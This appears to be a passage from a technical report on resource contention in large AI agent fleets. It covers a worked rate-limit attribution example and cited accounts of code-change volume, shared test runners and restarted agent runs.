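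Suppose the provider has a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute and rejects a call from B that needs 20,000. According to the log, A used 430,000 tokens in the preceding minute and the other eight agents used 60,000, so B's call would have brought the total to 510,000. The call would have gone through without A's usage, at a total of 80,000, but also without the other eight agents' usage, at 450,000. A's load was therefore necessary for the failure but not sufficient. It makes sense to act on A because it used more than eight times an equal share of 50,000, while the other eight averaged 7,500 each.

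### Accounts of large agent teams

Several 2026 accounts describe contention in large fleets, but few give a failure rate. Anthropic (2026) reports that its code changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, and that its system for storing and combining code became the biggest bottleneck in development. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its automated tests alone fetch copies of the code about 25 million times a day. These figures measure load but don't give the share of agents' tasks that failed or ran late because of it.

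The same bottleneck can occur at a much smaller scale. PHP Boy Scout's *One runner and a fleet of agents* (2026) describes a week in which a fleet of agents worked on 21 problems at once while all its automated tests shared three slots on one virtual machine. If 21 ten-minute test jobs arrived together, the last three would wait an hour to start.

Martin reports that before Anthropic moved its agents to separate virtual machines, it had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor capacity. This is strong evidence of contention at that scale. But the figure counts whole runs on one demanding kind of work, so a team with ten agents can't use it to estimate how often one agent's load will make another fail.
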